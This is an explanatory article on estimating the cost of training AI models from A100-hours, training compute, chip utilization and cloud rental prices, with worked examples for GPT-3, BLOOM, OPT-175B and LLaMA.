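# A100-hours and rental prices as units for estimating AI training costs

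## What an A100-hour measures

Training a large AI model occupies hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few developers publish what this cost them, so outsiders estimate it by working out how many hours of chip time the training took and multiplying by the chip's hourly rental price. For models of the early 2020s, the chip is most often Nvidia's A100. An A100-hour is one A100 occupied for one hour, whether or not it is working at full speed.

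How much an outsider has to estimate depends on what the developer disclosed. OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that training took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations but doesn't give the cost. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the cloud company Lambda, Li converted that number into 355 years of work for a single V100, the chip that preceded the A100, which comes to $4.6 million at $1.50 an hour. *LLaMA*, by Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), reports that training the largest of Meta's LLaMA language models takes about 21 days on 2,048 A100s, or roughly 1.03 million A100-hours, but it doesn't give the cost either. Many developers disclose less. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* analyzed the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's model-sharing site and found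 no public information about the training chips for more than 40% of them.

### The chip

The A100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. It went on sale in May 2020, according to Data Centre Review's *Nvidia debuts first Ampere-based GPU, the A100 for data centres* (2020). The first version had 40 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia announced an 80-gigabyte version that November, according to insideHPC's *At SC20* (2020).

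The A100-hour became the usual unit because so many developers trained on A100s. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI models, counts 85 that used the A100, more than for any other chip. The total rose from about 13 at the end of 2021 to 38 a year later and 72 at the end of 2023. By August 2025 only 13 more had been added, while the H100, Nvidia's next data-centre chip, had reached 24. An estimate in A100-hours for a well-known model from 2021 to 2023 therefore probably describes the hardware it was trained on. For later models the figure is more often converted from another chip, and Epoch AI now states the computing power of leading developers in H100-equivalents.

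### From operations to hours to dollars

The estimate starts from a count of operations. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines a FLOP as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers handle decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Some papers write "flops" for a total and others write "FLOPS" for a speed, so readers have to check which one a figure refers to.

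Training compute is the total FLOP used in a training run. Estimates usually cover only the final training run, which produced the released model, and leave out experiments, failed attempts and smaller versions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend the same boundary for applying the EU's AI Act. They argue that discarded experiments advance the field in general and do not add directly to any one model's capabilities.

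Peak throughput is the manufacturer's maximum FLOP/s for a chip, and it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation, and Epoch AI notes that developers have moved towards shorter ones over time. Nvidia's A100 datasheet (2021) lists 19.5 trillion FLOP/s at ordinary 32-bit precision and 312 trillion at 16-bit, the figure that estimates of A100 training normally use. It also lists 624 trillion "with sparsity", which applies only when half of the model's parameters are zero in a fixed pattern, so that the chip can skip them. Using 624 instead of 312 by mistake halves the estimated hours if the rest of the calculation stays the same.

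The 40-gigabyte and 80-gigabyte A100s have the same peak computing speed, so calculations based on that peak treat an hour on either as equal. In practice, the 80-gigabyte version can be faster. In a benchmark that Nvidia published, it trained a large recommendation model up to three times as fast as the 40-gigabyte version.

No chip runs at its peak for a whole training run. Model FLOP/s utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak throughput used for the operations the model mathematically requires. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. The rest is lost while the chip waits for data to move through its memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

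The same study writes training compute as a product of four things: the number of chips, the peak throughput of each, the duration of training and the utilization. The number of chips times the duration in hours is the number of chip-hours. Solving for that quantity, with 3,600 to turn hours into seconds, gives the first of the two identities on which every estimate of this kind rests:

A100-hours = training compute ÷ (peak throughput × utilization × 3,600)

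The second turns hours into money:

cost = A100-hours × price per hour

A training run of 10²³ FLOP needs about 223,000 A100-hours at 40% utilization and costs about $445,000 at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. At 30% utilization, the same run needs about 297,000 hours and costs about $594,000, a third more, because hours vary inversely with utilization.

An estimator who already has the hours can skip the first identity. For the LLaMA run, the number of chips and the days of training are enough to calculate the hours. The GPT-3 estimate started from the number of operations, so the estimator had to assume a speed to convert them to hours.

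One A100-hour is 1.12 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak and about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ at 40% utilization. The table gives figures across the typical range of utilization, again with $2 as a placeholder price.

| Utilization | FLOP in one A100-hour | A100-hours for a run of 10²³ FLOP | A100-hours in one petaflop/s-day | FLOP per dollar at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 445,000 | 385 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
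| 40% | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 223,000 | 192 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 60% | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ | 148,000 | 128 | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100% (peak) | 1.12 × 10¹⁸ | 89,000 | 77 | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ |

### Petaflop/s-days and FLOP per dollar

The petaflop/s-day in the fourth column is older than the A100. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), a survey of how much computation well-known AI systems had used, defined it as 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day. This is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 77 A100-hours at peak and 192 at 40% utilization. OpenAI compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time. The GPT-3 paper uses it alongside plain FLOP and gives the model's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) still reports its training runs in the same unit.

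The petaflop/s-day is a unit of computation, despite having "day" in its name. It isn't tied to a particular chip, and a run's total in petaflop/s-days doesn't depend on how well the hardware performed. When OpenAI knew only the number of chips and the training time, it estimated computation by assuming that GPUs achieved 33% of their peak speed, unless it had better information.

FLOP per dollar goes a step further and takes the hours out of the calculation altogether:

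FLOP per dollar = (peak throughput × utilization × 3,600) ÷ price per hour

Dividing training compute by FLOP per dollar gives the cost. For GPT-3, Li assumed a V100 running at 28 trillion FLOP/s for $1.50 an hour, which works out to 6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar. This unit makes it easier to compare runs across years and chips. But it combines the chip, the utilization and the price into one number, so a twofold difference between two estimates could come from any of the three.

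A similar-looking figure, often called price-performance, divides a chip's FLOP/s by its purchase price and doesn't account for rent. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that price-performance at 32-bit precision grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%, for GPUs used in machine learning. Rents may not follow at the same pace, but hardware improves so fast that a FLOP-per-dollar figure is of little use without a date.

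### Time occupied, not work done

An A100-hour is one hour of access to an A100 GPU, whereas a petaflop/s-day is a fixed amount of computation. The rental price of an A100-hour is the same however much computation the GPU does in that time.

The team planning BLOOM, an open multilingual language model, knew its budget in A100-hours before it chose the model's size. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an allocation of 52 servers, with eight A100s each, for 18 weeks on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. The team set aside four servers as spares. Running the other 384 chips for 3,024 hours gave a budget of 1,161,216 A100-hours.

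The team's estimate of how much computation it would get from a fixed number of A100-hours depended on its assumptions. It expected each chip to deliver 100 trillion useful FLOP/s, 32% of peak, which gave a total of 4,838 petaflop/s-days. At peak throughput, the same hours would yield about 15,100. The team then rounded its figure down to 4,500 to allow for downtime and for inefficiencies such as the slow start of training.

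Utilization also depends on which calculations are counted. Le Scao and colleagues equate their 100 trillion FLOP/s with about 150 trillion on a fuller count that includes calculations the chips repeat to save memory. On that count, the chips run at 48% of peak, a measure called hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU). Using 48% instead of 32% in the first identity would cut the estimated hours by a third, for the same model on the same machines. The team also points out that FLOP are always estimated rather than measured directly, and practice varies widely from paper to paper. Hours are more reliable, at least when the developer reports them, because measuring them takes only a clock and a count of chips.

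Even so, the total depends on whether "occupied" includes spare chips. The four spare servers held 32 chips, or another 97,000 A100-hours over 18 weeks, which the budget leaves out. If the project had rented all 52 servers from a cloud company, it would have paid for the spares too.

The A100-hour is a good unit for estimating costs but a poor one for comparing how much computation went into two models. Cloud companies charge for time, so multiplying the number of hours by the hourly price gives the cost. However, two runs of a million A100-hours each could differ threefold in training compute if their utilization were at opposite ends of the typical range.

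### Four meanings of "training cost"

A dollar figure for a training run can refer to at least four different things, and it is not always clear which one a published figure refers to. Cottier and colleagues estimate all four.

- Rent is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, or what a customer would have paid a cloud company for the run.
- Amortized hardware cost is the part of the hardware's purchase value that the run used up, given how quickly chips lose value as better ones appear.
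- The purchase cost of the cluster is the whole up-front price of the chips, servers and networking, most of which remains useful after the run ends.
- The cost of the whole project adds experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning to the final run, along with the pay of the researchers and engineers.

These measures of cost give very different figures. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues put the amortized cost of hardware and energy for the final run at $40 million. They estimate that buying the hardware cost $800 million, twenty times as much. Counting hardware use over the model's whole development, still amortized, gives $90 million before salaries. OpenAI drew part of this distinction in its 2018 survey, judging that the largest runs of the day used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, "although the amortized cost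 is much lower".

The right sense of "cost" depends on the question. Cottier and colleagues recommend the purchase cost for judging how much capital a newcomer needs, and the amortized cost for studying the economics of training and running models over a longer period. Multiplying A100-hours by a rental price gives the rent, which approximates what the developer paid if it rented its chips at about that price. For a developer that owns its chips, the figure is the price of repeating the final run on rented machines.

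## Counting the A100-hours of a training run

Rental-price estimates and amortized hardware cost estimates both start from chip-hours. To estimate the amortized cost, Cottier and colleagues multiply chip-hours by a depreciated hardware price and add 23% for networking. With either method, if the chip-hour count is a third too low, the estimated chip cost is also a third too low.

The most reliable count is one the developer publishes, as Meta did for LLaMA. The next best method is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run. An estimator who doesn't know those numbers has to divide the training compute by an assumed speed per chip. This is the least reliable method, because outsiders rarely know how fast the chips ran.

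BLOOM's developers published enough to try all three. *BLOOM* (2022), their paper on the finished model, reports 1,082,990 compute hours. The run took about 3.5 months on the planned 384 A100s and four spare servers. The model has 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and processed 366 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each chip reached 156 trillion FLOP/s in the fastest configuration.

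| Method | A100-hours for BLOOM |
|---|---|
| Hours the developers reported | 1,082,990 |
| 384 chips × 3.5 months | 980,000 |
| 416 chips (including spares) × 3.5 months | 1,060,000 |
| Training compute ÷ speed, at 40% utilization | 861,000 |
| Training compute ÷ speed, at 156 trillion FLOP/s | 689,000 |

The reported hours fit 416 chips better than 384, so they probably include the spares. The estimate at 40% utilization is a fifth too low. The estimate based on the developers' own speed figure is worse, at more than a third too low, because it combines two incompatible ways of counting operations.

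Even a reported total may omit some GPU-hours. *Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a Swiss supercomputer and puts the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours. That figure excludes failures, downtime, early performance problems and the time spent loading the model. With overheads, the developers think a realistic run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which is 47% more than the main-run figure.

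### Six operations per parameter per token

If the developer gives only the size of the model and the amount of training text, a simple rule gives the training compute. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying the numbers that represent a token by large grids of parameters. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running total, so the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes two operations per parameter.

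The backward pass works out how the error in that prediction would change with each parameter. It takes twice as many operations, as Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, explain, because it has to calculate gradients (rates of change) for the inputs of each layer as well as for its parameters. The training program uses the parameter gradients to update the model and the input gradients to continue the calculation in the layer before. That makes four operations per parameter, and six in total:

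training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

This is usually written 6ND, with N for parameters and D for tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI's own figure is 3.14 × 10²³. For BLOOM the rule gives 3.87 × 10²³. Putting 6ND into the formula for A100-hours gives:

A100-hours ≈ 6ND ÷ (312 × 10¹² × utilization × 3,600)

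Korthikanti and colleagues give a more detailed count that includes attention, which the rule leaves out. A standard layer where h numbers represent each token has about 12h² parameters. Multiplying by them takes 24h² operations per token in the forward pass, or two per parameter. Attention, the step that compares each token with the others in a sequence of s tokens, takes another 4sh operations per token, which increases the total by a fraction s/(6h). For GPT-3, which has an h of 12,288 and a sequence length of 2,048, the increase is only 2.8%.

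### Where the rule breaks down

Attention takes up a larger share of the operations when the sequences are longer or the model is narrower. For a model with 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 57.9 billion operations per token, 22% of them for attention. Multiplying the full parameter count by six gives 48.2 billion, which is 17% too low. Attention operations per token grow in proportion to the sequence length, so at 131,072 tokens, the paper's formula gives more than four times as many operations for attention as for everything else. Developers often train on long sequences only in a short final stage, which an estimator can count separately.

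In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so N has to be the number of active parameters, those that a single token uses. If 10 billion of a model's 100 billion parameters are active, using the total would overstate the training compute tenfold.

Even people with access to the training code can miscount a run's operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs at Nvidia that appeared to run at 54.27% utilization, one of the best results on the company's clusters. The model compressed its data to a quarter of the width before passing it to the experts, but the software counted operations as if the experts worked at full width. This inflated the count about threefold, and the correct utilization was 18.45%.

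D is the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats, which may differ from the size of the dataset. BLOOM's dataset had about 341 billion tokens, and its developers added 25 billion repeated ones when new research suggested training for longer. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of about 180 billion tokens for OPT-175B, Meta's model of the same size as GPT-3, but the training schedule covered 300 billion. Using the dataset size as D would lower the compute estimate by 40%.

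Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, doesn't fit the rule well either, because generating the attempts also takes chips. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection configured up to 1,920 GPUs for the learning step and up to 8,576 for generation. Applying 6ND to the tokens the model learned from would leave out the compute used for generation. This omission matters little for models from the A100 period, when most of the compute went into the initial training on text, but it is a serious problem for recent ones.

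### What utilization counts

Dividing 6ND by a speed works only if the speed refers to the same operations. Developers often quote one that includes extra work.

The extra work comes from a shortage of memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Korthikanti and colleagues calculate that for models of 22 billion to a trillion parameters, the activations and other data held in memory during training exceed an A100's 80 gigabytes, even when the model is split across many chips. The usual solution is to discard most of the activations and run the forward pass again when the backward pass needs them. This adds two operations per parameter per token, for a total of eight.

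With full recomputation, a chip performs eight FLOPs per parameter per token, of which the model requires six. Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) counts all eight and model FLOPs utilization (MFU) counts only the six, so HFU is about a third higher for the same run. A chip that repeats a lot of work can have a high HFU and still train the model slowly.

Korthikanti and colleagues show how much MFU and HFU can differ. They trained a model with 530 billion parameters on 2,240 A100s and measured an MFU of 42.1% with full recomputation. The chips then perform eight operations for every six that MFU counts, so HFU was about 56%. Next, they recomputed only the activations that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic, and changed how the chips share the work. MFU rose to 54.2%, but HFU would have been about 55%. The chips were about as busy in both cases, but the improved method trained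 the model 29% faster, a gain that HFU alone would not show.

The formula in Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, makes the extra work explicit:

training time ≈ 8 × tokens × parameters ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip)

"Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM" estimates that training a model of GPT-3's size would take 34 days on 1,024 A100s at 140 trillion FLOP/s each, or about 833,000 A100-hours. This estimate counts eight operations per parameter per token, including those used to recompute activations. The 6ND formula counts only six, so dividing it by 140 trillion gives 625,000 hours, which is a quarter too low. Six operations give the correct total when paired with three quarters of that speed, 105 trillion FLOP/s.

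The last row of the BLOOM table contains this mistake. The 156 trillion FLOP/s almost certainly includes repeated work, because the planning team had equated 150 trillion FLOP/s counted that way with 100 trillion useful FLOP/s. Counting eight operations instead of six raises the estimate from 689,000 to 919,000 A100-hours. That is still 15% below the reported total, partly because 156 trillion was the fastest speed rather than the average, and probably also because the total includes the spares.

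The "GPU utilization" shown in monitoring tools differs from both of these. It usually measures the share of time the chip was running any program, regardless of how much arithmetic the program did. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that it can stay high while MFU falls, for instance when the chip spends its time moving data to and from memory. A reported figure such as "95% GPU utilization" therefore can't be used in the formula.

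### Speeds on A100s

The table puts published A100 speeds on both bases. Where a source gives only one of them, the other assumes full recomputation.

| Run | All operations, trillion FLOP/s per chip (HFU) | Required operations only (MFU) |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues, models of 1.7 billion to 1 trillion parameters | 135–163 (43–52%) | 101–122 (32–39%) |
| OPT-175B | up to 147 (47%) | 110 (35%) |
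| BLOOM, fastest configuration | 156 (50%) | 117 (38%) |
| BLOOM, average over the reported hours | 132 (42%) | 99 (32%) |
| Korthikanti and colleagues, 530 billion parameters, full recomputation | 175 (56%) | 131 (42%) |
| The same model with the improved method | 172 (55%) | 169 (54%) |

OPT's 147 trillion operations per second is in the left-hand column because it probably includes repeated work. This is an inference from Meta's total for the run, 4.30 × 10²³ operations. 6ND gives only 3.15 × 10²³, while eight operations per parameter per token, plus a little for attention, gives almost exactly Meta's total.

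BLOOM's average is the only figure in the table that comes from the hours of a complete run. The others are short measurements or top speeds. BLOOM's average of 99 trillion useful FLOP/s is very close to the 100 trillion the team assumed when planning the project.

### What slows the chips down

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split the work among many chips, which then have to exchange results. They can divide each layer among several chips, give each group of chips different layers, or give copies of the model different parts of the training text. Most large runs combine these methods. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination could halve the speed, even with fast connections. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that on a cluster of 512 GPUs, assigning servers to a job at random can also congest the network and slow the job by a factor of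 two to three.

*MegaScale* (2024) describes a system for training on more than 10,000 GPUs and identifies communication as the main bottleneck at that size. Its engineers had chips exchange data while calculating, which raised MFU by 6.2 percentage points from 47.7%.

Giving different layers to different chips also creates idle time. The chips with the last layers have to wait for the first results to reach them, and the chips with the first layers run out of work before the others finish. Narayanan and colleagues give the ratio of idle time to working time as (p − 1)/m, where p is the number of groups of layers and m is the number of portions into which the developer divides each batch of training text. With 8 groups, the idle time is 11% of the working time if there are 64 portions and 44% if there are 16. Small batches are slow partly because they allow fewer portions.

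Adding chips without enlarging the batch can therefore be very wasteful. Narayanan and colleagues tested this on a GPT-3-sized model with a fixed batch of 1,536 sequences. They compared their own method with ZeRO-3, which spreads the model's data over all the chips and, in this test, didn't split the calculations within the model.

| Method | Chips | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Days for 300 billion tokens | A100-hours |
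|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-3 | 384 | 144 | 90 | 829,000 |
| ZeRO-3 | 768 | 88 | 74 | 1,364,000 |
| ZeRO-3 | 1,536 | 44 | 74 | 2,728,000 |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 384 | 153 | 84 | 774,000 |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 768 | 149 | 43 | 793,000 |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 1,536 | 141 | 23 | 848,000 |

With ZeRO-3, doubling the number of chips from 768 to 1,536 saved no time, so it doubled the A100-hours. The other method took less than a third as many A100-hours to train the same model on 1,536 chips. An outsider who knew the model, the number of tokens and the type of chip, but not the software, could still misestimate the A100-hours by a factor of three.

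Ordinary mistakes can be just as expensive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics job on 256 H100s in which someone had left a debugging option on. The option made the chips check every exchange of data over a slow connection, so they did no useful arithmetic for most of each step. Turning it off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5. Outsiders can't detect an error like this unless the developer reports the hours.

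### Downtime and OPT-175B

These speeds apply only while the chips are running. During a long run, some hardware fails, and the whole job often has to stop until engineers replace the failed parts.

Training OPT-175B on 992 A100s took about two months. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. They removed over 100 servers from the job. At each manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. The run also became unstable several times for mathematical reasons. When this happened, the team went back to an earlier copy and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model. Going back to a saved copy discarded any work done since it was made, and an estimate based on 6ND leaves out the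 A100-hours used for that work.

Dividing Meta's total of 4.30 × 10²³ operations by 147 trillion FLOP/s gives about 813,000 A100-hours. That is 793.5 hours of training on 1,024 chips, a chip count that also appears in Meta's records for the run, or 819 hours on the 992 chips in the paper. Two months have about 1,440 hours, so by this calculation the 992 chips spent only 57% of that time on training that contributed to the final model.

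Multiplying 992 chips by 60 days gives 1.43 million A100-hours, 76% more than the 813,000. Over the two months, useful operations averaged about 20% of peak, compared with 47% at the quoted speed. Dividing 6ND by 147 trillion gives 595,000 hours, less than half of the 1.43 million.

The right total depends on what the estimate is for. A customer who reserves a cluster for two months also pays for it during restarts, so the calendar figure is closer to what they would owe. But that figure is too high if the developer used the chips for other jobs while the run was down. The 813,000 is probably too low even for the productive hours, because 147 trillion was the highest speed and slower periods would have taken longer.

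BLOOM lost much less time. One or two GPUs failed each week, and spare servers took over automatically. The training run saved a copy of the model every three hours, so a failure could destroy at most three hours of work on 384 chips, or 1,152 A100-hours. At two failures a week for 15 weeks, the most that could have been lost this way is about 35,000 A100-hours, or 3% of the reported total. A software bug and a shortage of disk space caused the longer stoppages, which lasted 5 to 10 hours.

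No single allowance for downtime fits both runs. When an estimator has only calendar dates, it makes sense to treat chips times days as an upper limit for the final run and to check the developer's paper for restarts and spare machines.

### Testing the 40% assumption

When neither hours nor speed is reported, estimators usually assume a utilization, often 40%. In *BYOD*, Kuiper and Bagheri (2026) used this figure to compare the costs of several diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. They chose 40% because an earlier study had reported 39% to 45% on H100s. In an appendix, they checked their method against two models whose developers had published both token counts and hours.

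For LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, the method predicts 77,519 hours on an H100-class chip. The developers reported 130,000, which implies a utilization of 23.9%. For Fast-dLLM v2, the method predicts 123 A100-hours and the developers reported 768, which implies 6.4%. The table also includes this calculation for BLOOM and Apertus, using the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for Apertus because its chips are from the same generation.

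| Model | Predicted chip-hours at 40% | Reported chip-hours | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 861,000 | 1,082,990 | 32% |
| Apertus 70B | 4,730,000 | about 6,000,000 | 32% |
| LLaDA | 77,519 | 130,000 | 23.9% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 123 | 768 | 6.4% |

The prediction is too low in all four cases, by about a fifth for BLOOM and Apertus and by 40% for LLaDA. The Fast-dLLM v2 case is weak evidence of how well the chips ran, because its training method feeds in a clean and a corrupted copy of each text together and uses an unusual form of attention, so it needs many more operations than 6ND allows for. Kuiper and Bagheri describe the implied utilization as a diagnostic, not a measurement of the hardware.

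The two checks are too few to correct the other estimates in the comparison, but they show how uncertain those estimates are. For iLLaDA, a later 8-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens, the 40% assumption gives 404,449 hours. If its training was only as efficient as LLaDA's, it would have needed about 678,000 hours.

Larger samples also suggest that 40% is high for an ordinary training job. Pedersen and colleagues found that utilization on a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35% to 50% that engineers consider healthy. Across 608 jobs on H100s, the average was 25.1%. Large jobs were not necessarily more efficient, as nine jobs on 5,888 chips averaged 13.6%. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports medians of about 19% to 21% for runs on up to 400 H100s, even after excluding the time spent saving and testing the models.

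These figures don't apply directly to a well-known model's final training run. Many of the jobs on Nvidia's clusters were research experiments, and a job that finishes in a day isn't worth weeks of tuning. The H100 also has about three times the A100's peak at 16 bits, so when data arrives too slowly, it uses a smaller share of that peak. For large A100 runs by experienced teams, the evidence suggests an MFU of roughly 30% to 40% while the chips are running, with the best-tuned systems above 50%. A less experienced team, or one using an unusual architecture, could easily be at 20%.

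### Checks on an estimate

Whenever a developer reports hours, an estimator can turn the formula around and calculate the utilization they imply:

implied utilization = 6ND ÷ (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak throughput)

For an A100 run, a result above about 60% almost certainly means that one of the inputs is wrong. The best result in Korthikanti and colleagues' tests was 56.4%, for the model with 530 billion parameters, and that was a measurement of individual training steps with no failures. Common causes of an impossible value include:

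- hours that count servers instead of chips, which makes the result eight times too high on a standard eight-chip server
- hours that cover only one stage of training
- the total parameters of a mixture-of-experts model in place of the active ones
- the A100's 32-bit peak in place of its 16-bit peak

The 60% limit is unreliable for newer chips that train in shorter number formats. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures 4-bit training against the chip's 16-bit peak, so utilization can exceed 100% without any error. This problem doesn't arise on the A100, which has no 4-bit or 8-bit floating-point mode.

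A very low value is harder to interpret. It may mean that the hours include experiments or downtime, that the training method needs more than six operations per parameter, or that the run was inefficient. Pedersen and colleagues' data include groups of large jobs that averaged 12% to 14%, so a result in that range is no reason to reject the developer's hours.

Another useful check is to divide the reported hours by the number of chips and compare the result with the dates of the run. For BLOOM, 1,082,990 hours on 384 chips would be 117 days, 11 more than the 3.5 months in the paper, because the reported hours include the spare servers.

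When no hours have been reported, an estimate based on a single utilization figure looks more precise than it is. For BLOOM, assuming 25% utilization gives 1.38 million A100-hours, while assuming 50% gives 689,000. The developers reported a total about halfway between the two.

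## Choosing a rental price, and how A100 prices moved from 2020 to 2026

The hourly price can change a cost estimate even more than the assumed utilization can. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began renting out A100s in November 2020. Its eight-A100 server, the p4d, cost $32.77 an hour without commitment and $11.57 an hour with a three-year reservation (Trader, 2020, *AWS Enables 4,000-GPU UltraClusters with New P4 A100 Instances*). That is $4.10 or $1.45 per A100-hour, so a training run of a million A100-hours would cost $4.1 million or $1.45 million.

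### Kinds of rental price

Customers who pay the list price, which cloud companies call the on-demand price, can start and stop at any time. A committed price is lower because the customer promises to pay for one or three years, whether or not they use the chips throughout. AWS gives a bigger discount to customers who commit to one family of servers than to those who want to be able to switch.

Spot prices apply to a cloud company's currently spare capacity. They move with demand, and the company can take a server back while a job is running. AWS also offers Capacity Blocks, which let customers pay in advance to rent servers for fixed dates.

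Holori's cloud price tracking page, *AWS p4d.24xlarge Price*, shows how much these prices differed for one server on 19 July 2026. The last row of the table comes from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which lists rates that AWS planned to update in October 2026.

| Way of renting a p4d server in mid-2026 | Price per server-hour | Price per A100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| On demand (list price) | $21.96 | $2.74 |
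| One-year commitment, any kind of server | $16.71 | $2.09 |
| Three-year commitment, any kind of server | $15.00 | $1.87 |
| One-year commitment, this family only | $13.92 | $1.74 |
| Three-year commitment, this family only | $9.37 | $1.17 |
| Spot, lowest to highest over 24 hours | $8.50–$17.92 | $1.06–$2.24 |
| Capacity Block | $11.80 | $1.48 |

Spot capacity wasn't always the cheapest option. It averaged $1.83 per A100-hour that day, more than the one-year committed price, and the price in some of AWS's Virginia data-centre zones was twice that in another. Three months earlier, Vantage's *p4d.24xlarge* listed a spot price of $1.30.

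Spot servers are also poorly suited to large training runs. Holori gives an interruption rate of 15% to 20%. At that rate, a job on 1,024 chips (128 servers) would lose 19 to 26 servers, and each loss could stop the whole job. A spot price is more realistic for small experiments that can restart easily.

Marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where many owners rent out their machines, have the lowest prices. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* shows an A100 there for $0.53 an hour on 14 November 2026. The cheapest listing a week earlier was about half that price, so the minimum depends heavily on which machines are free. The $0.53 listing was for the PCIe version of the A100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot. A large training run needs hundreds of chips with fast connections between them, which nobody can assemble from the cheapest single listings.

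Rental prices also depend on the seller. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run large general-purpose clouds, often called hyperscalers. Specialist GPU clouds, or neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, mostly rent out AI chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. In the May 2026 edition, large clouds listed the same GPU at three to six times the lowest specialist price. This compares a typical large-cloud price with the lowest specialist price, so it overstates the difference for most customers.

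Even large cloud providers rent GPUs from specialists. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on specialist GPU clouds. If a developer used Microsoft's cloud, the chips may therefore have belonged to another company, but the developer would still have paid Microsoft's price.

### What the hourly price includes

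Besides its eight A100s, a p4d server has 48 Intel processor cores, 1.1 terabytes of memory, 8 terabytes of storage and a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, according to Trader. The hourly price has to cover all this hardware, plus electricity, cooling, the building, staff and AWS's profit.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that, for the leading models they studied, AI chips made up only 44% of the amortized cost of owning and powering the hardware on average. The rest of the server accounted for 29%, networking between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. These figures leave out the building and its staff. Rent has to cover both, as well as the provider's profit, which is probably one reason why estimates based on rental prices average about twice the amortized cost.

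Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a commercial operating system, adds $1.04 an hour, or about 9%, to the price of a p4d server in a Capacity Block, while ordinary Linux adds nothing. An estimator can usually ignore this charge because it is small compared with the differences between kinds of price.

Memory makes a bigger difference to the price. The A100s in AWS's p4d servers have 40 gigabytes each, and those in its p4de servers have 80. In a Capacity Block, the p4de costs $2.21 per A100-hour, 50% more than the p4d. Meta trained both OPT-175B and LLaMA on 80-gigabyte chips, so a p4d price could be too low for them even if the date and the type of contract are right.

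### Epoch AI's rule for choosing a price

Cottier and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, needed a consistent way to choose prices for dozens of models. They had collected 90 rental prices from 2015 to 2023, for many kinds of chip. Their rule has five steps:

1. Find prices for the right chip from the provider the developer most likely used. For Google's own labs this is Google Cloud, and for OpenAI it is Microsoft Azure, because of the companies' partnership.
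2. Estimate when the developer obtained the chips, by subtracting the training time and a further two months from the model's publication date. If the training time is unknown, use the median of about 33 days.
3. Take the price dated nearest to that day.
4. Use the price for a three-year commitment by default.
5. If no price fits, use the closest substitute, such as a price from another date or for a similar chip.

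The fourth step has the largest effect. At AWS's launch prices, choosing the three-year price instead of the list price cuts the estimate by 65%.

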